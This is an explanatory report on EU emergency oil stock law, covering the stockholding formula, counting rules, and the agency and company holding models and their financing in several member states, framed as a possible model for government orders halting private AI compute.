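# National Laws on Emergency Oil Stocks in the European Union and Their Use as Models for Halting AI Compute

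## What the 2009 oil stocks directive requires

Emergency oil stocks are reserves of crude oil and refined fuel that a country keeps against a sudden loss of supply. Oil still made up 38% of the EU's energy mix in 2024, according to the European Commission. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2009), the oil stocks directive, requires every member state to have national rules that secure these reserves. The rules settle in advance who holds the oil, who pays for it, how officials check that it exists and who may order its release. Many place at least part of the burden on private firms such as refiners and importers, which must act as the rules prescribe if an emergency occurs.

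People who plan for a halt to artificial intelligence have a reason to study these laws. Private companies own most of the data centres and chips that developers use to train and run AI models. A government that wanted those companies to stop or limit their work at a few days' notice would do better with an existing law than with one written during the emergency, and European legislators have been writing such laws for oil for more than half a century. The comparison is obviously weak in one respect, because oil laws make firms hold stocks and then release them, whereas a halt order would make firms stop what they are doing.

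### From the first stock rules to the 2009 directive

The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, adopted its first rules on oil stocks in December 1968. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 68/414/EEC* (1968) required each member state to hold 65 days of the previous year's average consumption in each of three groups of products: petrol and similar aviation fuels, diesel and kerosene, and fuel oils. A state that produced its own oil could deduct the share of consumption that oil met, up to 15%. Stocks counted only if they would be fully at the state's disposal in a supply crisis, and governments had to consult one another before drawing stocks below the minimum, except in urgent cases or for minor local needs. Both requirements are still in the law. In December 1972, ten months before the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the Council of the European Communities'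 *Council Directive 72/425/EEC* (1972) raised the minimum from 65 days to 90 and gave states until 1 January 1975 to build up the extra stocks.

The embargo led a group of industrial countries to found the International Energy Agency (IEA) by treaty in November 1974. Latvia's law accepting the treaty, the Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (2024), reprints the text. The treaty requires each member to hold enough reserves to sustain consumption for 60 days with no net oil imports. It also provided for a later rise to 90 days, which the IEA decided on in November 1976. The treaty defines reserves more loosely than the European rules do, since standby production and the ability to switch to other fuels can count alongside oil in tanks. Each country must also have a programme for cutting oil consumption ready at all times. A prepared order to use less oil arguably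 resembles an AI halt more than the stocks do.

Before the 2009 directive, the European Community measured oil stocks in days of consumption and the IEA measured them in days of net imports, so a state that belonged to both had to calculate its stockholding obligation twice. The directive combined the two measures in one formula. It replaced the earlier European acts from the end of 2012, which was also the deadline for most states to have their new national rules in force. The European Commission's *Consultation on the Oil Stocks Directive*, part of a later review, lists closer alignment with the IEA among the directive's aims, along with better availability of the oil, more transparency and less paperwork. The alignment is deliberately incomplete, since a net exporter of oil has no stockholding obligation under IEA rules but still has one under the directive.

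### Who carries the duty

A directive is an EU law that requires governments to achieve a result and leaves each of them to pass the national rules needed to achieve it, a step called transposition. Article 3 requires member states to adopt whatever laws are appropriate to keep enough oil stored for their benefit somewhere in the EU. A refinery's obligations come from its own country's law, not from the directive itself. Each state sets the penalties for breaking that law, but Article 21 requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". If a government delegates the task of holding stocks, the state remains responsible for the total under Article 11.

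The Council of the EU let governments choose who holds the oil, and national systems now range from a single agency to duties that fall entirely on companies. Article 7 allows a state to set up one central stockholding entity (central agency), a non-profit body that buys, maintains and sells oil stocks in the general interest. Article 8 deals with states that place duties on an "economic operator". The directive doesn't define that term beyond excluding the central agency from it in Article 7, so each national legislature has to decide whether it covers refiners, importers, wholesalers or others, and above what size. A national statute that copied the directive's wording would leave companies unsure whether it applied to them.

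The directive classifies oil stocks by why they are held. Emergency stocks are the oil that a state must keep available to meet the minimum in Article 3, whoever owns it. Commercial stocks are what companies hold for their own business beyond what the law requires. Specific stocks are refined products that the state or its central agency owns and holds under the stricter rules of Article 9. One tank may contain all three, because the directive permits companies to mix emergency oil with their own. Specific stocks may also count towards the emergency minimum if they meet the conditions for both, but no other oil may be counted twice.

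### The 90-day and 61-day formula

Article 3 requires each member state to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports or 61 days of inland consumption, whichever is greater, using daily averages from a past calendar year. For example, two hypothetical states each consume 60,000 tonnes a day. State A has net imports of 50,000 tonnes a day, so it must hold 4.5 million tonnes, based on its imports. State B has its own oil fields and net imports of 20,000 tonnes a day, so it must hold 3.66 million tonnes, based on its consumption.

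| Tonnes of crude oil equivalent | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days of net imports | 4.5 million | 1.8 million |
| 61 days of consumption | 3.66 million | 3.66 million |
| Duty (the greater figure) | 4.5 million | 3.66 million |
| Stocks needed once 10% comes off | 5.0 million | 4.07 million |

The two tests require the same stocks when net imports equal 61/90 of consumption, or about 68%. The import test applies above that share and the consumption test below it. Under the import test alone, state B would have to hold only 30 days of its consumption. The Council accepted in the preamble that domestic production adds to security of supply, but it did not want oil-producing states' obligations to differ much from those under the previous law. The European Union's *Oil Forum* (2025), a set of slides from September 2025, places Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands under the consumption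 test.

A state calculates its oil imports and consumption in crude oil equivalent, a common unit for crude and refined products. To calculate imports, it multiplies its net imports of refined products by 1.065 and adds its net imports of crude and other refinery inputs. To calculate consumption, it adds up deliveries of the main fuels, from petrol to fuel oil, and multiplies the total by 1.2. Both calculations exclude fuel for ships on international voyages.

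A state calculates its daily averages from the previous calendar year's figures, except that from 1 January to 30 June it uses those from the year before that. Figures for 2025 therefore determine the duty until 30 June 2027, and figures for 2026, a year of crisis in the oil market, apply from 1 July 2027. A state whose imports fell during the crisis may then have to hold less oil than before, which is an odd result for a rule meant to secure supply, though the consumption test limits the drop.

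The lag used to end on 31 March. *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2018/1581* (2018) extended it by three months, with effect from 1 January 2020, to give administrations more time and perhaps to lower the cost of compliance. The same amendment removed a threshold from the rules for deducting naphtha, a light product that goes largely to the chemical industry, from the import figure. The original text prescribed a flat 4% deduction where naphtha yield was 7% or less and a different method above that level, so some states saw their duty swing from year to year for reasons unconnected with security. Every state may now choose to deduct the flat 4%, its average naphtha yield or its actual naphtha consumption. A second amendment of 2018, which the law collection Lexaris reproduces, changed only the date by which states must send the Commission the yearly summary of their stock register,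 from 25 February to 15 March.

### Which oil counts

Under Annex III, every state must deduct 10% from the oil stocks it counts towards its duty. The deduction roughly allows for oil that operators could not draw out in practice, such as the residue at the bottom of storage tanks, which states may include in their count. State A therefore needs 5 million tonnes to meet a duty of 4.5 million. If it held exactly 90 days' worth, it could report only 81 days and would be in breach.

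The tonnage a state must store also depends on whether it holds crude or refined products. The directive deducts a further 4% from crude stocks for naphtha. It multiplies refined stocks by 1.065 if the state counts the whole range of products, or by 1.2 if it counts only the main fuels, and the state must keep to one method for the whole calendar year. State A would need about 5.21 million tonnes by actual weight if it stored only crude, but about 4.17 million if it stored only the main fuels and used the factor of 1.2. This gives states a reason to store refined products, which is sensible because a country can use petrol and diesel without a working refinery.

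Governments may count oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals, barges and tankers in port, but not oil in pipelines, rail cars, filling stations or tankers at sea. They may not count military stocks either, although *Κομισιόν* (Gaveas, 2026) reports that the reform the Commission proposed on 2 December 2026 covers strategic fuel stocks for defence needs. They may count working stocks, the oil a refinery or terminal needs to keep running, but this is doubtful because releasing all of that oil could bring the plant to a standstill. The flat 10% deduction may or may not cover the amount that has to stay in place.

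Article 5 also requires emergency stocks to be available and physically accessible at all times. The holder must have arranged where the oil is kept and how it will be transported, so that it can reach users soon enough to help. States must be able to verify the stocks at any time, including stocks that companies have mixed with their own oil, and must prevent legal or practical obstacles to their use. In an emergency, no state may block the release of oil that it stores for another. Article 20, on emergencies, requires states to have contingency plans and procedures for releasing stocks.

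Article 12 forbids a state to include in its reported stocks any oil that is under a seizure order, or whose owner is bankrupt or has entered into an arrangement with creditors. The rule makes sense if creditors might take the oil, but it also means that the failure of one large company can push a state below its minimum overnight, even though all the oil is still in storage. In its reply to the European Commission, Denmark's energy ministry said this unintended effect limits the benefit of protecting stocks in a bankruptcy. Anyone who relies on private holders faces the same problem, which the directive addresses mainly through public ownership.

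### Specific stocks and the product mix

Specific stocks are voluntary. Under Article 9, a state may commit to holding a set number of days' worth of refined products, which it or its central agency must own and keep within the EU. It chooses from 14 categories, which include petrol, diesel, jet fuel and heavy fuel oil but not crude. The chosen categories must together account for at least 75% of inland consumption, and the number of days must be the same for each, so that a government cannot fill its quota with whichever fuel is cheapest to store. For state A or state B, which each consume 60,000 tonnes a day, 30 days of specific stocks would be at least 1.35 million tonnes (75% of 60,000, times 30).

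Specific stocks have much stronger legal protection than other emergency oil. Only the central agency may receive the power to buy or sell them. When they share a tank with a company's oil, nobody may move the state's portion without prior written permission from both the owner and the authorities, or the central agency, of the country where the tank stands. Article 10 also gives specific stocks unconditional immunity from enforcement action, so if a storage company goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot seize them. The counting rules are stricter too. When a state reports specific stocks separately, it may include only oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals and pipeline tankage, and in return the 10% deduction does not apply.

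A state that does not commit to holding at least 30 days of specific stocks for a full calendar year must instead hold at least a third of its whole obligation as refined products from the same list, again covering 75% of consumption. For state A that is 1.5 million tonnes, and companies may own all of it. A state with less than 30 days of specific stocks must also report to the Commission by the end of each January on how it ensures its emergency oil is available and how it would control the oil's use in a disruption.

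The directive's preamble says the Council left the level of public ownership to each government "at this stage", and this has not changed since 2009. A state that commits to a level publishes its commitment, which must last at least one year, in the EU's Official Journal. During that period, it may let the level fall only to replace old stock with new. Afterwards, a government that no longer wants the expense can let the commitment lapse and return to the one-third rule and the January report.

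## Choosing between an agency, companies and a mix of both

When a country has to keep about three months of oil in reserve, its legislature must decide who will hold it. European laws use four models. A central agency can hold all or nearly all of the stocks, as in Germany, or a government body can hold them, as in the Czech Republic in 2008. Greece and Sweden left the whole duty to oil companies in 2008. Most states split the duty between companies and a public holder, and Spain, France and Italy each divide it differently.

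Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, told clients in April 2026 that countries still differ in how they use central agencies, which firms they require to hold stocks and which products they cover.

### Who holds the oil in each state

The fullest comparison of the models, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Emergency Oil Stock Legislation* (2008), predates the directive and draws on surveys of the member states. The percentages below are calculated from the tonnages it reports. "Public" means that a government or an agency holds the oil. The third column shows the public share of all emergency stocks in November 2006, and the fourth compares those public stocks with the 90-day duty the Commission estimated for 2008.

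| State | Holder in 2008 | Public share of stocks | Public stocks as share of duty | Yearly cost per tonne, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Agency | 74% | 107% | €18 |
| Hungary | Agency | 85% | 100% | €49 |
| Slovenia | Agency | 100% | 70% | €43 |
| Czech Republic | Government | 100% | 90% | €24 |
| Slovakia | Government | 100% | 71% | €19 |
| Greece | Companies | 0% | 0% | – |
| Italy | Companies | 0% | 0% | €39 |
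| Luxembourg | Companies | 0% | 0% | €25 |
| Sweden | Companies | 0% | 0% | €35–50 |
| Austria | Agency and companies | 0% | 0% | €31 |
| Belgium | Agency and companies | 0% | 0% | €20 |
| Cyprus | Agency and companies | 75% | 47% | €50 |
| Denmark | Agency and companies | 0% | 0% | – |
| Estonia | Agency and companies | 52% | 26% | €323 |
| Finland | Agency and companies | 40% | 58% | €2 |
| France | Agency and companies | 60% | 67% | €29 |
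| Latvia | Agency and companies | 8% | 3% | – |
| Netherlands | Agency and companies | 42% | 78% | €19 |
| Portugal | Agency and companies | 36% | 61% | €34 |
| Spain | Agency and companies | 32% | 33% | €27 |
| Bulgaria | Government and companies | 61% | 15% | €881 |
| Ireland | Government and companies | 60% | 84% | €40 |
| Lithuania | Government and companies | 61% | 39% | €105 |
| Poland | Government and companies | 23% | 14% | – |
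| Romania | Government and companies | 44% | 30% | – |

The fourth column is the better guide to how far a state relied on companies. German firms reported large stocks, which lowers the public share to 74%, but the agency alone held more than the entire duty required. In Bulgaria, by contrast, a public body held most of the emergency oil, but the country had so little that this covered only 15% of the duty.

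The zeros for Austria and Denmark depend on how "agency" is defined. In each country, a privately owned stockholding body held most of the oil. The survey recorded that oil as belonging to industry, although the Commission thought the body could be considered an agency. Partly for this reason, the assessment gives the number of states that relied entirely on companies as five, six and eight in different places. Ownership of the oil doesn't distinguish the two systems either, because oil companies often own the stocks that an agency holds. The word "agency" is therefore not enough, and a drafter has to specify who may move the oil and on whose orders.

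Several rows are out of date. Belgium had set up an agency by 2008, too late to appear in the 2006 tonnages, and Italy has since added a public holder. Malta did not answer the survey, and Croatia did not join the EU until 2013. The United Kingdom, which also relied entirely on companies, has since left the EU.

### The options the Commission weighed in 2008

The Commission compared four options. It could leave the law as it was. It could keep the national models but send auditors to inspect them, at a cost of about €50,000 per country audited. It could require every government to own 90 days of oil and store it apart from commercial stocks. Or it could require 30 days of government or agency stocks and let each state decide how to arrange the rest.

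Full public ownership would have revived much of a proposal that the Commission made in 2002 and later withdrew, but without its increase in required stocks to 120 days or its power to use stocks against volatile prices. The obstacle was the cost of buying a complete set of emergency stocks for the EU, about 135 million tonnes, which would have been around €55 billion at the oil price of October 2008. Governments would have had to borrow the money, raise taxes or charge consumers, while companies would have made a large one-off profit from selling their emergency stocks.

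The Commission also doubted that Europe needed 90 days of oil with such strong guarantees. It calculated how many days of stocks would have replaced the oil lost in each of 17 disruptions since 1970. The worst was the production cut by the oil exporters' group OPEC from April 1999 to March 2000, which removed oil equal to 4.5% of world demand for 360 days, or about 16 days of consumption. Government and agency stocks in the EU already averaged more than 40 days, so the Commission settled on 30 days as a compromise.

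That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every oil-consuming country holds stocks and helps replace the loss. In practice, mainly OECD members do this. They are mostly rich countries and consumed 58% of the world's oil in 2004, as the Commission acknowledged in a footnote. If they had to replace all the missing oil, the worst case would rise from 16 days to about 28, and a 30-day reserve would leave almost no margin.

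Public stocks of about 30 days would have cost much less than stocks of 90 days, and about half of the member states already had them. The five states that relied wholly on companies, including the United Kingdom, would have needed a total of 12.5 million tonnes, nearly half of it in Italy. Buying that oil would have cost about €5 billion, but a state could avoid the purchase by creating an agency and having companies transfer existing stocks to it. The Commission recommended this option and suggested adding audits.

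### The case for public ownership

The main argument for public stocks is that the oil is more likely to be available when a government needs it. Companies usually keep their emergency stocks in the same tanks as their working stocks, and some states let them count the working stocks towards their stockholding duty. In a crisis, the companies would need those working stocks for their own operations, so they would add nothing to supply.

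Nobody knew how large this overlap was. When the Commission asked governments how much oil their industry needed for daily operations, the answers ranged from 2 days of consumption in Greece to 94 in the Netherlands. Part of that range comes from differing interpretations, because the questionnaire did not define the quantity precisely. Italy, where companies held the entire reserve, answered 36 days, so on a cautious reading more than a third of its reserve was doubtful. Some administrations apparently lacked full knowledge of these stocks.

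Companies may also have reasons not to cooperate. A firm that expects prices to keep rising has an incentive to hold its oil even after the government allows it to sell. Another might use its emergency stocks for ordinary business before any release and accept the penalty. A non-profit agency has neither incentive.

A public release is easier to measure, too. Agencies usually sell by tender, so officials know how many tonnes left the tanks. With company stocks, the government lowers the legal minimum and hopes that firms sell the difference. The IEA reviewed its members' joint release after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and found that some countries using company stocks could not show that any extra oil had reached the market. Public stocks supplied 56% of that release, although they made up only 37% of IEA members' stocks in 2007. The 2005 release is fairly good evidence about accountability,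 but weaker evidence of how the models would cope with a severe shortage, because it used under three days of stocks in total.

Governments and firms disagreed about who should own emergency stocks when the Commission consulted them. Some wanted governments to own all the oil, while others thought public ownership unnecessary and asked for freedom to fit the system to national circumstances. Most respondents on both sides opposed keeping emergency oil in separate tanks. Fuel deteriorates and its specifications change, so holders have to replace it from time to time, which is cheaper when the oil sits in a depot from which a company regularly sells. Emergency oil in such a depot is also closer to its users. The Commission accepted shared storage, on condition that holders keep proper accounts and that no emergency oil moves without the government's consent.

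### What the Council changed, and what states did next

The Commission's formal proposal was already milder than the option it had recommended, because it made public stocks voluntary. According to the European Parliament's summary, a state "may irrevocably undertake" to maintain a minimum level of "dedicated stocks", which the state or its central agency would own.

The Council replaced the irrevocable promise with a commitment of at least one year, and the dedicated stocks became the specific stocks of the final directive. The Council also weakened the protection of other emergency oil. The proposal would have barred any financial or legal charge on it, so a company could not have pledged it to a bank, whereas the directive requires states to prevent obstacles to its availability. The 30-day figure remains only as the threshold for the one-third rule and the January report. An irrevocable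 promise would have given better security, but it might have discouraged governments from making any promise.

States nevertheless moved towards public stocks. Five changed their model while transposing the directive, according to the European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2017). Two went from companies alone to a split system, and two from a split system to an agency. The agencies' share of EU emergency stocks rose from 49% in January 2013 to 55% in December 2014. In the 2007 survey, government and agency stocks together made up 38%, though the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

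The evaluation can't show that this shift made Europe safer. The European Commission conceded that no major disruption had tested the directive, and it measured success largely by confidence. About 80% of respondents to its public consultation thought the directive had made stocks more available, and just under 70% thought it had made them physically easier to reach. Many respondents were agencies, companies and officials who run the system, and the Commission warned that their views might bias the results. Trinomics, the consultancy behind the supporting study, also found that a large majority of stakeholders considered the system more credible than before. Its data on storage costs covered only four countries, too few to rank the models.

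The 2026 crisis reopened the question. The European Commission (2026) invited experts to two workshops in July on revising the directive to address weaknesses the crisis had exposed. Gaveas reports that the package the Commission presented on 2 December would strengthen its powers.

### Spain, France and Italy: three ways to split the duty

In a split system, the law has to divide the stocks between the public holder and the companies. Spain divides them by number of days, France lets each company choose between two percentages, and Italy uses the directive's category of specific stocks.

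Spain's rules rest on its hydrocarbons law of 1998 and a royal decree of 2004. The public holder is CORES, a public-law corporation to which the oil companies belong and which a ministry supervises. In the early 2020s the system worked as follows:

1. The law set a total of 92 days, based on sales or consumption over the previous year.
2. CORES held 42 of those days as strategic stocks.
3. Wholesalers, and large buyers that import for themselves, held the other 50 days, each in proportion to its own volume.
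4. The companies paid CORES a fee on what they sold, which covered the cost of its 42 days.
5. CORES also monitored whether the companies held their 50 days.

A wholesaler that sold 1,000 tonnes a day would keep 50,000 tonnes itself and pay CORES to keep another 42,000. The split is the same for every company, so the system is simple to enforce and the state has a known public reserve whatever happens to the companies. But an importer with few tanks has to find room for as many days of oil as a refiner does. CORES's role has grown over time. In November 2006 its stocks equalled just under 30 days of the duty, and Spain missed the Commission's proposed threshold by only 38,000 tonnes.

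France has the oldest stock duty of the three. A law of 1925 made oil firms reserve a quarter of what they had delivered over the previous 12 months. A quarter of a year is 91 days, and the Commission suspected that the modern 90-day standard came from tradition of this kind, since no analysis of risk seems to lie behind it. The present system dates from a law of 1992, now part of the energy code, and still uses a percentage of past deliveries:

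1. Each company that puts fuel on the mainland market has to cover 29.5% of the volume it released the year before, or about 108 days.
2. The company chooses whether to hold 44% of that quantity itself or only 10%.
3. It passes the remaining 56% or 90% to CPSSP, a committee of the oil trade under state supervision, and pays a fee for it.
4. CPSSP relies on SAGESS, a company whose shareholders are the oil operators, to buy and store the oil.

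These percentages also describe the rules of the early 2020s. A company that released a million tonnes would have to cover 295,000 tonnes, and would keep either 129,800 or 29,500 of them in its own name. A refiner with spare tanks will tend to choose the larger share and save the fee, while a supermarket chain that imports fuel will tend to choose the smaller. The choice reduces the burden on firms without storage but still leaves every firm with some oil to look after. However, it also makes the size of the public reserve depend partly on what companies choose. France limits that uncertainty by setting the committee's lower share at 56%.

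Separating the fee collector from the owner of the oil gives each body a clear job, with CPSSP dealing with the companies and their obligations and SAGESS handling storage. SAGESS can also mix its oil with other oil in the depots where it rents space, which the European Commission described in 2008 as standard practice in France.

Italy came to public stocks much later. It created an agency in 1998, but ten years afterwards that agency was still not operating, and companies held all 18.7 million tonnes of the country's emergency oil. Legislative Decree 249 of 2012, which transposed the directive, set up a new central agency called OCSIT and gave its tasks to Acquirente Unico, a state-owned company that had been buying electricity for households. The split works in this order:

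1. The ministry sets the national duty each year and divides it between OCSIT and the companies.
2. OCSIT buys refined products and holds them as specific stocks.
3. Companies hold the remaining days in proportion to the fuel each released the year before.
4. As OCSIT adds stocks, the companies' part shrinks, towards a target of 30 days for OCSIT and 60 for the companies.

The 30-day target matches the directive's threshold, and building up to it in stages spreads the cost. The Commission calculated in 2008 that Italy lacked 5.9 million tonnes of public stocks, which would have cost about €2.4 billion at the prices it used. But a gradual build-up leaves Italy dependent on company stocks for years, and it may never happen, since the agency of 1998 was created by law but abandoned without ever holding any oil.

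### How the models compare

Public stocks were cheaper than company stocks in the Commission's survey, at an average of €25 a tonne a year against €48. The gap narrows to about €23 against €39 without Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania, which were still buying their first stocks. The company average then covers only three countries, and Italy accounts for nearly four-fifths of the oil. Luxembourg's company stocks cost €25, less than those of several agencies. Finland's figure of €2 suggests that governments did not all count the same expenses. The survey refutes the common claim that companies are always cheaper, as the Commission said, but it doesn't establish that public stocks are cheaper.

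A plausible reason for agencies to cost less is that they often borrow at good rates, because the state guarantees their debts. Agencies spent 52% of their money on storage, 31% on financing and under 2% on administration, so cheap borrowing matters far more than a small staff. The survey does not include the cost of the guarantee, which falls on taxpayers if an agency cannot repay.

British estimates support the same conclusion, though the sums are small. When the United Kingdom considered replacing its all-company system with a central stocking body, the Department of Energy and Climate Change (2013) estimated a net benefit of £13.7 million. The department's *Compulsory Stocking Obligations on Refiners and Non-Refiners in the UK* (2015) estimated that its preferred change to the companies' obligations would have a net cost of £10.1 million.

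Small firms do worst when companies carry the whole duty. A refiner needs large working stocks anyway, whereas an importer can operate with much less. Suppose a refiner normally keeps 40 days of oil and an importer 15. A uniform 90-day duty makes the refiner add 50 days and the importer 75, and the importer may have no tanks to put them in. Some governments have tried a lower duty for importers or an exemption below a certain turnover, but the Commission noted that a firm can then escape the full duty by dividing itself into smaller companies. An agency that charges everyone the same fee per tonne removes most of the problem. In a split system, the relief depends on how many days of oil companies must still keep themselves. Before any further delegation, an importer keeps 50 days in Spain, 60 under Italy's target, and as few as 11 in France.

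A government can control emergency stocks more easily in a crisis if a public agency holds them, because it has only one body to instruct and can count the oil sold. However, the Commission concluded from earlier disruptions that company stocks reach the market faster, because they are already in the supply chain. Even a government that owned all the stocks would depend on companies' pipelines, lorries and depots to deliver the oil.

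For a country with many importers and little refining, an agency is the strongest choice because it treats firms equally and keeps the reserve out of their commercial decisions. Direct government holding makes most sense in a small state that can pay for the oil from its budget and wants the minister to control the stocks without an intermediary. It does not guarantee sufficient stocks. Slovakia's public stocks in 2006, when the country was still building up its reserve, would have met only 71% of the duty estimated for 2008. Leaving everything to companies works best where a few large refiners have ample storage and the state has inspectors who can tell emergency oil from working oil. It also means the government does not have to buy any oil. A split between public and company stocks suits a large country with both refiners and importers. The public part gives the state a reserve it can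 rely on, and the company part adds volume and speed. The United States and Japan use the same arrangement, with government stocks of nearly 60 and about 80 days of net imports respectively in 2008.

Governments have fewer options for AI compute. They can buy oil years before an emergency, but they can't secure in advance a private company's willingness to switch off its machines. Unless the state owns the data centres, a halt order has to rely on the company model, in which the firm that must act may also be the one that loses most by acting. Doubts about whether company oil stocks exist separately from daily business, and whether firms will release them, therefore deserve more weight for AI compute than the agencies' success.

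A country can change its system later, but doing so is risky. When Belgium moved from company stocks to an agency, the new agency failed to collect all the oil the country had previously reported. In spring 2008 Belgium had 64 days of stocks under the European rules of the time, but was required to hold 90.

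## Setting up and paying for a central agency

A country that moves from company stocks to an agency has to supply the agency with oil, which Belgium struggled to do in 2008, and then pay to hold that oil for decades. Most agencies buy their oil with loans, so they need a legal form that lenders trust and an income that covers storage and interest. The law also has to settle who controls the agency and its income. The directive leaves nearly all of this to national legislatures. Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland have given their agencies different legal forms, while the Czech Republic uses a government office.

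### What the directive lets an agency do

Under Article 7, each state may set up only one agency, anywhere in the EU, and may not set up "any other similar body". The agency must be non-profit but may make a surplus, and the German and Dutch agencies both reported one on their running costs in their latest accounts. An agency's main purpose must be to hold stocks, either for the directive or for an international agreement such as the IEA treaty, but it may also do other work. The Dutch agency, for instance, analyses the oil market for its ministry.

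An agency may delegate the management of stocks for a fixed period, but only to another member state where the oil is stored, that state's agency, or an economic operator such as a company that runs storage tanks. A company that takes on this work may not delegate it further. If the oil is stored abroad, both countries must approve the arrangement in advance. For specific stocks, the agency may delegate management but not buying or selling.

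Article 7 also covers agencies that hold oil for companies with their own duty to keep stocks. The agency must continuously publish how much of each product it can hold for them, and must announce its conditions at least seven months ahead. It must treat all companies alike, but may ask for a guarantee. It may charge no more than the full cost of the service, and only once the stocks exist, so somebody has to lend the money to buy them. Article 7 sets no such limits on a general fuel levy, the main source of income for the agencies in this section, so any limit has to come from national law.

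### Legal form and ministerial control

Germany's agency, the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), is a public-law corporation. Membership is compulsory for any company based in the EU, Switzerland or Norway that commercially imports petrol, diesel, heating oil or jet fuel into Germany or produces them there. Members pay a contribution on every tonne. EBV had 94 members at the end of March 2025, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2024/2025*.

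Each member has at least one vote, and larger contributors have more. In March 2025, 73 of the 351 votes belonged to members with a single vote each. Based on the bands in which EBV reports the votes, the eight largest members held at least 183, a majority. The general meeting elects a council, which oversees the executive board and sets the contribution rate before each financial year. The economics ministry must then approve the rate with the finance ministry's agreement, a step that took six days in 2024.

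Otherwise the ministry has only legal supervision, so it can make EBV obey the law but doesn't direct its business. German law fixes how much oil EBV must hold with a formula, which a federal office applies each year, so the members can argue about cost but not quantity. Without the formula, the biggest contributors, who can outvote everyone else, might be expected to keep stocks as small as possible.

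The Dutch agency, COVA, is a foundation, so it has neither members nor shareholders. The climate and energy minister adopts its articles, appoints its four-member board and approves its budget and accounts, according to COVA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The board appoints and supervises the managing director. The minister also decides each year how much oil COVA must hold. In 2022, after the sanctions on Russia, the ministry raised that quantity from 3.5 to 4.1 million tonnes of crude oil equivalent by adding diesel. The duty calculated from the formula was about 2.3 million tonnes in 2025–26, so much of the Dutch reserve is held at the minister's discretion. The minister can therefore adapt the reserve quickly, but can also order more oil without settling how COVA will pay for it.

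Belgium's agency is a state-owned company. It appears as APETRA until mid-2025 and as ASEVA after that in the list of quarterly contributions in *Official rate for petroleum products in euros (inc. VAT)*, published by FPS Economy, the Belgian economics ministry. The ministry's energy directorate sits on the agency's board. The Court of Audit is one of the agency's two auditors and, according to FPS Economy, reports to Parliament every year on how the agency performs its public tasks. Belgium needs the extra scrutiny more than most countries because its industry has no stock duty of its own. According to the IEA, roughly 60% of the agency's oil is in neighbouring countries under bilateral agreements.

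Ireland's National Oil Reserves Agency (NORA) is also a state-owned company, governed mainly by the National Oil Reserves Agency Act 2007. The Czech Republic instead gave the task to its Administration of State Material Reserves, a government office that buys oil with money from the state budget. Such an office doesn't need loans or a levy, but its oil purchases compete with schools and hospitals for money, and taxpayers bear the cost whether or not they drive.

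The German form suits a country whose oil companies will bear the cost and can be trusted to monitor it. The Dutch and Belgian forms give ministers more influence and need fewer companies to cooperate. In either case, the statute should prevent those who pay from setting the quantity, as German law does, and should require whoever raises the quantity to raise the agency's income as well, which Dutch law doesn't yet do.

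### Borrowing to buy the oil

EBV finances its oil and storage sites mainly with loans and uses contributions for running costs and interest. Hungary's agency, HUSA, which is also an association of companies, works in a similar way. According to HUSA's *Budget for the year 2026* (2026), it essentially has to repay its stock loans only when it sells the oil. The levy can then stay low, because today's drivers don't have to buy a reserve that will also serve future drivers. However, the agencies may never pay off the debt, which is secured in practice by oil, whose price can halve within a year.

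Lenders accept the risk because the state backs the agency. German law rules out insolvency proceedings against EBV. Only an act of parliament can dissolve it, and the federal government would then take over its remaining debts. Moody's, a rating agency, gives EBV its highest rating, partly because it expects federal support if EBV runs short of cash. In March 2025, EBV owed €2,210.5 million to 95 lenders, mostly insurers, banks and pension funds, at an average interest rate of 2.78%.

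COVA borrows from the finance ministry instead. At the end of 2025 it owed €1,091 million, at an average interest rate of 1.13%. The climate ministry guarantees its loans up to €1,465 million, the oil is pledged to the state, and the state is liable for any debts left if COVA is wound up. The rate is low partly because many of the loans date from years when interest rates were near zero. COVA's average rate was 0.45% in 2022 and has risen every year since.

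A ceiling on guaranteed debt gives parliament some control, but it can become too low. COVA's ceiling dates from 2012 and, at the end of 2025, left room for another €374 million of borrowing, enough to buy about 620,000 tonnes of oil at €600 a tonne. The Dutch government intends to give COVA the whole national stockholding duty from 2028, so the ceiling may well need to rise.

The two agencies also differ in whether they own their storage. COVA owns none and rents tanks and caverns under contracts that run as late as 2035 and commit it to about €184 million in rent. EBV rents most of its tanks but stores 11.5 million tonnes in caverns at four sites that it owns for the most part or operates through a contractor. Caverns are cheap to use but expensive to close, and closing them accounts for most of the €617.6 million in provisions that EBV held in March 2025. EBV is looking for other uses,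 such as hydrogen storage, for the caverns it no longer needs. A new agency that expects oil demand to fall would probably do better to rent.

### Working out the levy

Suppose an agency borrows €600 million to buy a million tonnes of oil at €600 a tonne. Interest at 3% costs €18 million a year, and storage at €20 a tonne costs another €20 million. If companies sell 10 million tonnes of fuel a year, the agency needs a levy of €3.80 a tonne to recover the €38 million. A driver who fills a 50-litre tank with petrol pays about 14 cents towards the levy. The levy covers only interest and storage, so the loan stays at €600 million.

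EBV charged €3.56 a tonne in 2024–25 and planned to charge the same the following year. This is close to the imaginary agency's rate only by coincidence. EBV holds about 0.3 tonnes of oil for each tonne on which its members pay, three times as much as the imaginary agency, so it would have to charge about €11 if holding each tonne cost as much as in the example.

EBV can charge so little mainly because it bought much of its oil long ago. It values the oil in its books at an average of €188 a tonne and owes only €109 for each tonne it owns. It also pays less for storage, at about €6.50 a tonne before the cost of running its own caverns. In 2025–26, EBV planned to spend €301.5 million and take €26.3 million of that from reserves. Without the reserves, the levy rate would have been about €3.93. A country that set up an agency today and copied the German rate would soon run out of money.

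COVA is a better guide to what a new agency would pay. Its levy is €8 per 1,000 litres, or about €10.60 a tonne for petrol and €9.50 for diesel at the fuel densities FPS Economy uses in Belgium. The levy's income implies sales of roughly 10 million tonnes, the same as in the example, but COVA holds 3.7 million tonnes of oil instead of one million. At the example's costs, it would need a levy of about €14 a tonne. Its storage costs of €18 a tonne are close to the assumed €20. The saving comes from interest, which is about €3 per tonne stored, against €18 in the example.

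| | EBV (March 2025) | COVA (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
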